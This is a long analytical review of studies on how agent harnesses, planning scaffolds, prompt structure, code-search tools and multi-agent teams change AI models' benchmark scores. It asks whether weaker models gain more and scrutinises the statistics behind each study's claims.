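### Swaps with two models

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common assumption that a company's model works best in that company's own harness. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent kit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in deepagents, an independent harness that works with any provider. The 80 tasks included repairs to private code that the models were unlikely to have seen and programming-contest problems from after the models' training cutoffs. Each model attempted every task twice in both of its harnesses.

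| Model | Own company's harness | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The small average difference for Opus combines two large differences in opposite directions. On the 61 repair tasks, Opus scored 9.0 points lower in its own harness than in deepagents (interval −17.2 to −0.8). On the 19 contest problems, it scored 23.7 points higher in its own harness (interval +2.6 to +44.7). A test that shuffled the task labels gave p = 0.003 for the contrast between the two task types. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, but had predicted in the original plan that any advantage would depend on the type of task. GPT-5.5 showed no such contrast. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its repair scores differed by only 1.6 points.

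The choice of tasks may have affected the averages. In a screening round, both models attempted the same 256 tasks in their own companies' harnesses, and Arjmandi kept all 24 on which only one model succeeded. The screening totals imply that Opus failed 17 of these and GPT-5.5 failed the other 7. Opus may have failed some tasks because its own harness handles them badly, so the selection probably biases the comparison slightly against that harness and slightly in favour of GPT-5.5's. The small differences in the table are in those directions.

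The two models are almost equally strong, which is the larger limitation for judging whether capability predicts gain. Arjmandi also ran two models that scored lower, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 44.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 19.7%, but only in deepagents, so their gain from a change of harness can't be measured.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They ran each harness with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. The same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Liu and Han note that only the largest difference, equal to four tasks, had an interval that excluded zero. The research centre imec found a similarly small effect with three harnesses and two models. Success rates ranged from 44% to 53% and differed by about two or three tasks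 between harnesses.

### Why OpenCode helped in one study and not in another

Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent on issue repair with every Qwen model they tested, while Liu and Han found that it did worse with both of theirs. The studies used different models and tasks, but it may matter more that Hu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, while Liu and Han generally left it on.

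Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. OpenCode had trailed mini-SWE-agent by about 7 points with reasoning on, so these changes would put it ahead by about 7. A possible explanation is that Claude Code and OpenCode, the fuller harnesses, prompt the model to plan and check its work, which partly replaces its own reasoning.

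This explanation is tentative because it rests on one model and 45 tasks, where a change of 11 points is only five tasks. If it is right, switching off reasoning makes every model behave more like a weaker one, and OpenCode's lead in the experiment by Hu and colleagues partly reflects that setting. The same models with reasoning on would then gain less from OpenCode, and might do worse with it.

### What a small difference between two good harnesses means

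Swapping one harness for another measures only the difference between their gains. Suppose a weak model gains 40 points over direct answering in either harness, and a strong model gains 15. The weak model gains far more from having a harness, but the swap will show no difference for either model. Both harnesses let the model read and edit files and run tests, and most of the benefit may come from those abilities.

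Qwen3.8-27B's results show that a model can depend heavily on having a harness even when the choice between good harnesses barely affects its score. On the long-document tasks of LongHarness Bench, it scored zero when answering directly and 33% in mini-SWE-agent. On Liu and Han's larger set of repair tasks, replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code changed its score by about one point. The tasks are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

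Liu and Han's results do count against a narrower version of the claim, that weaker models need more structure than a command line provides. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better at issue repair in mini-SWE-agent than in either Claude Code or OpenCode, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the narrower claim were true.

However, that model is still fairly capable and solved about 70% of the larger set. The results may not extend to much smaller models, such as the 4.7-billion-parameter one that Wang and Huang tested, which could hardly use mini-SWE-agent. The swaps on issue repair are also limited evidence about long tasks such as those in ProgramBench, where Hu and colleagues saw the strongest models gain 7 to 9 points.

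A shallow inverse relation between baseline and gain could also have gone undetected. On Liu and Han's larger set, the baselines of the weakest and strongest models were about 22 points apart, so with a slope of −0.1 their gains would differ by only about 2 points. Liu and Han calculate that even a single comparison on these 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

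### Studies with large spreads

Other experiments have found much larger differences between harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in seven harnesses and found that the same model's success rate differed substantially between them. The Hermes Agent harness had the highest average with all three models. Liu and Han cite a 27.4-point spread among five harnesses on this benchmark with a single model.

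Part of such a spread can come from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one of these harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference of 54 points and twice the spread between the five harnesses. A harness that can't pass its finished work to the grader will score badly with any model, but a developer who used it with a proper connection would not see the same loss.

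*The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) reports another large difference, between two harnesses used as baselines for its own method. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts each, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73.0% of attempts with mini-SWE-agent but only 47.5% with SWE-agent, which is older and more elaborate. In leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected, SWE-agent outperformed mini-SWE-agent with older Claude models, so the older design may now hold back a stronger model.

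The repeated attempts suggest that intermittent faults, such as badly formed tool calls or runs that end too soon, are a more likely problem in SWE-agent than a poor strategy. With SWE-agent, the model solved 63% of the tasks at least once but only 32% both times, so about half of the tasks it solved were solved only once. With mini-SWE-agent, it solved 78% at least once and 68% both times. A harness that imposed a poor strategy would tend to make the model fail the same tasks each time.

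A large difference between harnesses can also reflect a real need. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens, which fills quickly when an agent reads code. Lewis compared a harness that kept the whole conversation with a version that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the modified harness and 43 with the original, a gain of 17 percentage points. The same changes also helped three other models without any adjustment. The harness addressed a context limit that affected every model, regardless of its ability.

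If weaker models depended more on their harness, their scores should vary more between harnesses. On the larger task set in Liu and Han's study, the gap between the best and worst harness was 4.7 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 9.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, but only about 2 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5. This seems to support the claim, but in log-odds the gap for Opus 5.5 was about 0.36, larger than the 0.23 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was in the middle of the group, had the largest gap.

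The two Qwen models' scores varied more between harnesses on the larger set because the fuller harnesses lowered their scores more. Both models did best with mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tested three models with each of six harnesses, similarly found that each model had recognisable ways of failing, but that these varied considerably with the harness.

### Letting the model decide

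In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for the strongest version of the inverse relation, in which a conventional harness goes from helping to harming once models are capable enough. They start from the "bitter lesson", the idea that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but more general methods eventually do better. Most harnesses fix the workflow, the tools, the time limits and the rules for shortening the history before the model sees the task. Zeng and colleagues think these decisions support weaker models but restrict stronger ones.

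Zeng and colleagues' harness, Freehand, has a prompt of about 200 words and prescribes no workflow. It gives the model a shell, control over its own memory and a meter that shows what it has used. The model sets its own time limit for each command and edits its own context. They compared Freehand with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own company's leading model. Freehand scored higher in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average. It also did better than a harness that offered only a command line but still fixed the workflow and time limits, so having few tools doesn't explain its whole advantage. With lower-tier models, the companies' own harnesses did better than Freehand.

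How to interpret this reversal depends on which harness is the baseline. As models improve, the gain from Claude Code over Freehand falls, which is the inverse relation, but in the same scores the gain from Freehand over Claude Code rises, which looks like complementarity. One possible reason for the reversal is that Freehand requires the model to manage its own time and memory, which a weaker model may do badly. Another is the model's familiarity with its own company's harness.

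A small test did not reproduce the reversal. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, built one harness with a fixed workflow and a freer one modelled on Freehand, and ran Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 twice on each of eight tasks in both. Each model passed all 16 attempts in the freer harness. In the fixed harness, Haiku passed 14 and Opus passed 15. All three failures came from a build that takes 35 seconds, which Alfred and Bob had included because the fixed harness stopped every command after 20 seconds. Both models passed every attempt at the other seven tasks, so the fixed workflow could not have raised the weaker model's score on them. The time limit harmed both models, and one extra failure by Haiku is no evidence that it harmed Haiku more.

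### One task, repeated ten times

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) gave two models the same job ten times with a harness and ten times without. The job was to build a web service that checks incoming requests, calls another service for product orders and publishes one result to a message queue. A run counted as a success only if the service passed all 178 acceptance tests.

| Model | Without the added harness | With it |
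|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The improvement for Luna is unlikely to be luck. If the harness had no effect, all seven failures would fall on the same side of the comparison only about three times in a thousand. This is one of the few tests that repeat the same task often enough to show how reliably each model completes it.

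The comparison between the models is much weaker, because Sol had no failures for the harness to prevent. Its gain would have been zero whether or not the harness would help it on a harder task. Sol's baseline is also uncertain, since ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. To compare the two gains, Jain would need a task that Sol sometimes fails.

All-or-nothing scoring makes Luna's gain from 3 to 10 hard to interpret too. The harness may have turned bad programs into good ones, or it may have only corrected one small mistake that Luna often made.

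Even the runs "without" a harness used an agent that Jain describes as Codex with GPT-6 Sol, and Codex already supplies tools and a working loop. The added harness consisted of specifications for the service's interfaces, examples, and tools that tested the code while the agent wrote it. Luna therefore received both more information about the job and more checking, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

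Luna also had more computation with the harness, which increased its token use and multiplied Sol's by about ten. A fairer comparison would give Luna the same number of tokens without the harness, so that it could review its work or start again. At a success rate of 30%, three independent attempts would produce at least one working service about two thirds of the time, but Luna would still need a way to identify which one worked.

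## Experiments designed to test the prediction

Most researchers who swapped harnesses on coding tasks looked for a relation between capability and the harness's effect after they had the scores. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that harness choice would matter less for more capable models. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested the related belief that more capable models do best with less structure. Both rejected the prediction they tested, but neither prediction is quite the same as the claim that weaker models gain more from a harness.

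### Starace's experiment on GAIA

Starace ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times in the plain loop of reasoning and action and in two planning harnesses. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one call writes a short plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third either accepts the answer or sends the work back for a new plan. In the planner-executor harness, one call writes a detailed plan without tools, and another follows it.

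Starace predicted that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst harness at Level 1, and Haiku's gap of 23 points confirmed this. The prediction about capability is harder to judge because of a software fault. In the two planning harnesses, Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's programming library could not read, which ended the attempt. Starace flagged 314 such attempts, all by Claude models and none in the plain loop.

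Starace therefore analysed three slices of the data. The primary slice includes every attempt and counts a crash as a failure. The robust slice drops the flagged attempts. The intersection slice keeps only the questions that every model completed in every harness (52 at Level 1 and 80 at Level 2). Crashed attempts at those questions still count as failures.

| Gap between best and worst harness, in points | Level 1, primary | Level 1, robust | Level 1, intersection | Level 2, primary | Level 2, robust | Level 2, intersection |
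|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Among the Claude models, the gap shrinks steadily with greater capability only at Level 1 in the robust slice. At Level 2, dropping the flagged attempts raises Opus's gap from 14 to 28 points, the largest gap in the experiment.

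### What Starace rejected

The formal test compared two versions of Starace's mixed-effects logistic model of single attempts, which accounts for each question's difficulty. One version assumes that each harness shifts the log-odds by the same amount for all five AI models, while the other lets the shifts differ between AI models, which adds eight parameters. If the extra parameters had no real effect, twice the improvement in log-likelihood would be about 8. It was 83 in the primary slice, 122 in the robust slice and 81 in the intersection slice.

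These values are probably somewhat too high, because the test treats a model's three attempts at a question as independent after accounting for the question's difficulty. Correcting for this would divide the values by three at most, and they would still be well above what chance would produce. Starace can therefore reject the idea that the harnesses affect all five models equally.

This test is not directional, so a significant result could mean that gaps shrink with capability, grow with it, or do neither. Starace judged the direction from the individual shifts. In the robust slice, the two planning harnesses raised Opus's log-odds by 1.20 and 1.29, and most other models gained less. But in the primary slice, the planner-actor-rater harness raised the log-odds by similar amounts for Haiku (0.39), Opus (0.40), Gemini (0.41) and Sonnet (0.52), and by 0.19 for GPT-5.5. None of the other models'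 shifts differed significantly from Opus's. Gemini had the largest gain in that slice, 1.10 with the planner-executor harness, which raised Opus's log-odds by 0.08. So the finding that Opus gained the most depends on dropping the flagged attempts.

The statistical model also pools the two levels, and Level 2 has more attempts. Starace therefore concludes that the prediction holds at Level 1 in the robust slice and fails at Level 2. Even at Level 2, Opus's gap of 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36) is not clearly different from Haiku's gap of 26 (17 to 36). The experiment is evidence against a rule that gaps always shrink as models improve, but it does not show that they grow.

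### Crashes, tools and reasoning

Dropping the flagged attempts is fair only if, without the fault, they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. The fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, so the dropped attempts were probably longer and harder than average. In the planner-actor-rater harness, Opus succeeded in 180 of 258 attempts at Level 2, and the fault affected 43 of the others. Opus scores 70% if those 43 count as failures and 84% if we drop them. If they had succeeded 56% of the time, as Opus did in the plain loop, the score would be 79% and the gap between the harness and the plain loop would be about 23 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

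Comparing only first attempts would avoid almost all of this problem, although it would leave a third of the data. Of the 314 flagged attempts, only 5 were first attempts, and none of those were by Opus.

A larger problem is that the plain loop had different tools from the planning harnesses. It had a web browser that keeps its state between calls instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Any gap between the plain loop and a planning harness therefore combines the effects of planning and tools. Starace points out that only the two planning harnesses can be compared cleanly.

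Opus's 28-point gap is between the plain loop and the planner-actor-rater harness. In the robust slice at Level 2, the two planning harnesses differ by only 1 point for Opus and 4 for Sonnet, but by 26 for Haiku. At Level 1 the differences are 3, less than 1, and 25 points respectively. So when the tools are the same, the choice of harness matters a lot for the weakest Claude model and hardly at all for the stronger two, much as Starace predicted. The pattern is less clear across companies, since Gemini's scores differ by 11 points at Level 2. The pattern also rests on one weak model that did badly in one harness.

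Starace switched off extended reasoning in every run. A separate planning call may do work the model would otherwise do in its own reasoning, which could enlarge the gain from both planning harnesses. Liu and Han saw something similar when they switched off reasoning in a Qwen model and its scores rose in the fuller harnesses. It is unknown whether reasoning would reduce Opus's gain more than Haiku's.

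Chance also inflates a best-minus-worst gap. Judging from the intervals Starace gives for pairs of harnesses, three equally good harnesses would by chance show a gap at Level 1 of about 4 points for Opus or GPT-5.5 and between 5 and 6 for Gemini. The observed gaps in the robust slice were 3, 4 and 6 points respectively, so the harnesses may not have differed for these models. The 95% interval for Opus's gap, 1 to 10 points, excludes zero only because a best-minus-worst gap cannot be negative. Haiku's gap is far too large for chance to explain, so correcting the bias would make the decline at Level 1 slightly steeper.

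### Harness sensitivity and gain

Haiku's large gap at Level 1 came entirely from a harness that lowered its score. In the primary slice, it scored 46% in both the plain loop and the planner-actor-rater harness, but 23% in the planner-executor. A developer already using the plain loop would not have gained by switching. Opus's large gap at Level 2 was an improvement over the plain loop, which was its worst harness.

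A sensitivity measure does not distinguish between those two results, but the claim that weaker models gain more is only about the second kind of change. The next table therefore shows each planning harness's gain over the plain loop in the robust slice.

| Model | Level 1 baseline | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Level 2 baseline | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
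| Haiku 4.5 | 46% | +2 | −23 | 31% | +19 | −7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | +13 | +13 | 52% | +22 | +19 |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | −2 | +1 | 56% | +28 | +27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | +4 | +6 | 69% | +6 | +17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | +3 | +4 | 76% | +2 | +6 |

At Level 1, Sonnet gained the most and the models on either side of it gained little, which resembles the threshold account. Opus gained almost nothing there, although its 83% baseline also left it less room to improve.

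At Level 2, the relation depends on the harness. A line fitted to the five models' gains against their baselines has a slope of about −0.4 for planner-actor-rater and +0.3 for planner-executor. In the primary slice the slopes are −0.2 and +0.4. Noise in the baseline explains little of this, because the baselines span 45 points and each has a standard error of about 4. Five models are too few to establish either slope, and Haiku's losses account for much of the positive one. Still, with the same models, questions and baseline, one harness seems to support the claim and the other seems to contradict it.

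The table also shows that the answer depends on whether capability means a model's tier or its baseline. At Level 2, the planner-actor-rater harness clearly helped all three Claude models but did not clearly help Gemini or GPT-5.5, which had the highest baselines. Starace concluded that the company mattered more than the tier, but the baselines explain the results equally well. Tier and baseline rank the models differently, since Opus is the most capable Claude model but came third of the five in the plain loop at Level 2.

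Wang and Huang's experiment with small local models was also partly registered, and the result again depended on how they measured the harness effect. They scored each harness from 0 to 1 and fitted three slopes to the same runs, each giving the change in a difference between harness scores for a tenfold increase in model size. The gap between the best and worst harness had a slope of +0.20 (95% interval −0.08 to +0.48). Mingbird's lead over goose, the rival they had named in advance, had a slope of −0.20 (−0.49 to +0.10). Its lead over whichever rival scored best at each size had a slope of −0.59 (−0.84 to −0.25). Only the last interval excludes zero, and that slope mostly reflects how fast the rival harness pi improved with larger models.

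Another experiment switched off the six checks that the Mingbird harness runs before accepting that a model has finished. This lowered the mean score by 0.08 with the 0.75-billion-parameter model and 0.12 with the 1.9-billion one, and made almost no difference with the two larger models. The results are only weak evidence that the checks substitute for model capability, because the interval for every difference included zero and repeating an identical set of runs sometimes moved the mean by 0.23.

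A rule that blocks repeated tool calls seems to have mattered more. When Wang and Huang switched it off for the smallest model, the mean fell by 0.41, and the model produced no file on eight of the eighteen tasks, though it had produced at least one on each of those eight with the full harness. In pi, which has no such rule, the same model issued one failing command 273 times in a row, until its context window was full. A larger model might break out of the loop without the rule, but Wang and Huang removed it only for the smallest model.

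### Cho's three levels of instructions

Cho tested six models on HEAT-24, a set of 24 small tasks in an invented project of twelve files. In some tasks the model has to report information from the files in a fixed JSON format, and in others it has to make edits or repairs. Every prompt contains all twelve files. The model has no tools and writes its answer as text, including any changes to files. A program then applies the changes and checks the result.

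The three conditions differ only in the instructions. The light prompt gives the model a role and the task. The balanced prompt adds four steps (plan, execute, check, respond) and a list of the files the model may change. The strict prompt has six stages, a similar file list, success criteria and instructions for verifying the work. Each model attempted each task once with each prompt, for a total of 432 runs.

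| Success rate | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Extra instructions lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's task success. With the balanced prompt, it failed nine of the 23 tasks it had solved with the light one, a change that would occur by chance at most about 1% of the time. All 18 of its failures with the two longer prompts were format errors. Cho suggests that a prompt full of process steps leads the model to describe its work instead of returning only the JSON. The model still completed every ordinary file edit and repair. A harness that extracted the JSON from a longer reply might therefore recover most of the loss, so the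 result is weak evidence about whether more structure harms the model's ability to do the task.

Qwen3.5 2B did best with a moderate amount of structure. With the light prompt, it failed every task, 15 of them because it changed the wrong file. The balanced prompt reduced those cases to seven and raised its score to 14 of 24. With the strict prompt, it again changed the wrong file 15 times, even though that prompt also listed the permitted files. Cho's explanation is that the model could not follow six stages of instructions. Alternatively, the longer prompt may have left too little room in the model's 4,096-token context window for the files and the reply.

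Two models showed no clear response. LLaMA 3.2 solved at most five tasks with any prompt, so it may have been too weak to use the instructions. Gemma4 E2B solved 22 tasks with every prompt and had little room to improve. Cho expected both to behave like weak models because of their size, but only LLaMA did. Gemma4 E2B is also larger than its label suggests, with 5.1 billion parameters in total (Bellam, 2026, *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*).

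Cho's other counterexample is Qwen3.5-122B, a strong reasoning model that did best with the strict prompt. But it solved only one more task with the strict prompt than with the light one, and four more than with the balanced one. Even if all four changes went in the same direction, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

Small differences like these are unreliable with only one run per task. Cho calls the results preliminary and recommends at least three repetitions. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings, the score rose from 73% to 87%. A different harness changed the model's score on those tasks by 20 points.

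Three of Cho's four capability tiers contain only one model each, so a difference between two of these tiers could equally be a difference between the two models. The fourth tier contains three small models, which all behaved differently from one another. Cho divided the strong models into chat and reasoning types only after seeing the results, and each type includes only one model.

High baselines also limit what the experiment can show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each failed only one task with the light prompt, so extra instructions could raise their scores by at most 4 points but could lower them by 96. Prompts with only random effects would therefore appear to harm these models. Qwen3.5 2B scored zero with the light prompt, so its score could only rise. When the gain from the balanced prompt is plotted against the light-prompt score, a line fitted to all six models has a slope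 of −0.48. Without Qwen3.5 2B, the slope is −0.01.

Finally, these are prompts rather than harnesses in the usual sense. The strict prompt tells a model to verify and recover, but nothing runs a test or returns an error to it. *It's Not the Size* (2026) gave the same three small models a pipeline that checks their output and retries up to twice with error feedback. That study included no strong models, so it can't show how the gain from a working checker changes with capability.

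### What survives both studies

Starace's result counts against the rule that the gap between harnesses always shrinks as models improve. Cho's result counts against a different rule, that the best amount of structure falls steadily as models become more capable. This rule is a version of the claim that stronger models need a simpler harness.

The results also contradict two weaker versions of the claim. Added structure does not always help a weak model, since Haiku lost 23 points in the planner-executor harness at Level 1 and Qwen3.5 2B gained almost nothing from the strict prompt. Weak models also do not always depend more on the choice of harness, since LLaMA 3.2 and Gemma4 E2B varied less than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

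The results still allow a weaker form of the claim, the threshold account, in which a weak model gains more only if it can use the help. This account is consistent with Qwen3.5 2B's improvement when given a list of permitted files and with Haiku's 19-point gain at Level 2 from a harness that checks and revises its plans. But neither study tested it directly, which would require measuring how often a model could do the harness's job unaided and how well it used the help.

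### A registered test of code-search tools

Bellam measured both for one step of a repair, finding the code to change. Nine open models from two families were given 500 SWE-bench issues from outside its Verified subset. They had to name the functions to edit but did not have to write the fix. In the baseline harness, they could list files, read them and search for text. The fuller harness added search by meaning and tools that follow the links between functions. Bellam ran every task five times and registered the hypotheses in a dated public record before drawing the tasks.

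| Model | Baseline | With added tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 |

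The registered comparison subtracted the 32B Qwen model's gain from the average gain of the 1.7B and 4B models. The difference was 6.3 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9), so the smaller models gained more, consistent with the inverse relation. Noise in the baseline cannot have produced this difference, because Bellam ordered the models by size and not by baseline score. The limits of the percentage scale cannot explain it either, because all the scores are far below 100% and the gain in log-odds is also larger for the two small models (about 0.7) than for the largest (0.1).

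However, the 14B model gained about as much as the 1.7B one, so the decline is not gradual and the result depends mainly on the largest model in each family. Gemma 4 12B is also a poor example of a strong model here, because it submitted no answer in more than half of its runs.

In a placebo condition, the added tools looked the same but returned random functions from the same project. Most models did no better with them than with the baseline tools, and two small models did worse, which showed that the content of the tools mattered. Part of the small models' gain still comes from formatting, because the real tools print function names in the form the answer requires. When Bellam avoided this problem by scoring only whether the model named the right files, the gain was 18 points for the 4B model and 2 for the 32B model.

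The gain is smaller at 32B mainly because this model already finds the code itself. With only the baseline tools, all the relevant functions appeared on screen in 27% of runs for the 1.7B model, 37% for the 4B model and 63% for the 32B model. The added tools raised this by about 23 points for each of the two smaller models and by 5 for the largest, which is direct evidence that the model's own ability substitutes for the tools.

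Bellam then changed the experiment so that every model saw the correct functions. Before the model's first turn, the harness ran a text search that returned them mixed with random ones. Compared with a search that returned only random functions, this raised the score by 7 points for the 1.7B model, 16 for the 4B model and 21 for the 32B model. The larger models were better at recognising the correct functions, as the complementarity account predicts. With the same models and tasks, real search tools helped the smaller models more, while a search that always returned the correct functions helped the largest model most. Bellam planned this part after reading the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

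Familiarity with old SWE-bench issues is unlikely to explain the difference. On 300 issues from after the models' release, the 4B model gained 11 points from the added tools and the 32B model gained less than 1.

Bellam switched reasoning off in the main runs, as Starace had done. With reasoning on, the 4B model's gain fell from 10.1 to 5.2 points and the 14B model's from 7.3 to 4.8, though the 14B model's drop could be due to chance. If planning harnesses behave like these search tools, Starace's gains are probably larger than the same models would show with reasoning on.

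The difference between the models' gains also depended on the baseline harness. When Bellam replaced the separate tools for listing, reading and searching with a single command line, the added tools raised the 4B model's score by 12.8 points and the 32B model's by 10.2. With the command line, the larger model found the code on its own less than half as often, so the added tools could help it more. The difference between the two models' gains fell from 7.5 points with the first baseline to 2.6 points with the command line, and the 2.6-point difference could be due to chance.

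## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

A developer can run several copies of a model on one task, often with another copy as an orchestrator that divides up the work and combines the results. Such a team is a kind of harness, because the model stays the same and the software around it controls the number of calls, the input to each call and when the run ends. Some harnesses in the earlier experiments worked partly this way. Starace's planner-actor-rater harness splits a question among three calls, and OpenCode lets a model hand work to subagents.

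Results about teams carry over to other harnesses only in part. The single agent in these experiments already has tools and a working loop, so the gain measures what coordination adds to an existing harness, not the value of the tools. Teams also have a disadvantage that most harnesses avoid, because each agent sees only part of the history and depends on messages for the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Still, the substitution account predicts that a model that plans and checks its own work well should gain little from other agents that do the same.

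### Four team designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. This group, mostly from Google and MIT, is separate from the Kim and colleagues who tested harnesses in ALFWorld. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations (each one model in one design on one benchmark) across four benchmarks. An April 2026 revision increased this to 260 across six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.

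Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for several rounds until they agree. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to three subagents and reviews what they return. A hybrid team works like a centralized one, but the subagents also send some messages directly to each other.

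Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and single agents equal computation, and report that both averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But a single agent took 7 turns on average, while a centralized team took 28. They also limited a single agent to 10 steps, but allowed a centralized team's three subagents 45 in total. A team's gain may therefore come partly from having more chances to act.

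### How the 45% rule arises

Kim and colleagues conclude that a team tends to help if a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks, and tends not to help above that level. They derive this rule from a regression with 20 coefficients:

P = β₀ + β₁I + β₂I² + β₃log(1+T) + β₄log(1+n) + β₅log(1+O) + β₆c + β₇R + β₈E + β₉log(1+A) + β₁₀S + β₁₁(I×E) + β₁₂(A×S) + β₁₃(O×T) + β₁₄(R×n) + β₁₅(c×I) + β₁₆(E×T) + β₁₇(S×log(1+n)) + β₁₈(I×log(1+T)) + β₁₉(A×T) + ε

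P is the success rate of the whole system, I is the model's score on a general capability index, T is the number of tools, n is the number of agents, and S is the single-agent baseline. The other variables describe coordination. O is the number of extra turns relative to a single agent, c is the number of messages per turn, and R is the similarity of the agents' outputs. E is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, and A estimates how much errors multiply as they pass through the team.

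All the predictors are standardized, so each one counts standard deviations from its own average. Let s be the standardized baseline and a the standardized value of log(1+n). In the April revision, the two terms that contain a are

0.040a − 0.236(s×a) = a(0.040 − 0.236s).

Adding agents raises the predicted success rate as long as the expression in brackets is positive. The expression reaches zero at s = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which is 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. Kim and colleagues convert this baseline to a success rate of about 45%.

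The average baseline in the study is also about 45%, and the coefficient of 0.040 is too small to distinguish from zero. So the crossing is near 45% largely because the chosen benchmarks have that average difficulty. If the same coefficients had come from harder benchmarks with an average baseline of 30%, the crossing would have been a little above 30%.

The crossing is also imprecise, and Kim and colleagues give no interval for it. The coefficient of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.155. If baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points, that uncertainty alone could put the crossing anywhere from about 39% to 58%.

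The regression predicts a system's success rate, not its gain over a single agent. The predicted gain is the full equation's value for the team minus its value for the single agent. The crossing formula uses only two of the equation's terms and holds the rest constant. But a team also changes O, R, E and A, and usually c, so the full equation could predict a gain above the 45% crossing point or a loss below it.

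### Which effect survives the correction

The April revision and Yang and Shi appear to contradict each other about how strong the evidence is. The revision concludes that capability saturation, the decline in a team's benefit as the baseline rises, remains statistically significant after a cluster-robust correction (p = 0.004). Yang and Shi write that the interaction behind the rule is not significant after that correction.

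The correction is needed because configurations on the same benchmark share tasks and tools, so the 260 configurations provide much less information than 260 independent observations. The revision's figures resolve the disagreement.

| Term | What it tests | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (S) | Whether systems score higher where single agents score higher | 0.001 | 0.004 |
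| Baseline × number of agents | Whether adding agents helps less as the baseline rises | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Baseline × error amplification | Whether the effect of amplified errors depends on the baseline | 0.022 | 0.030 |

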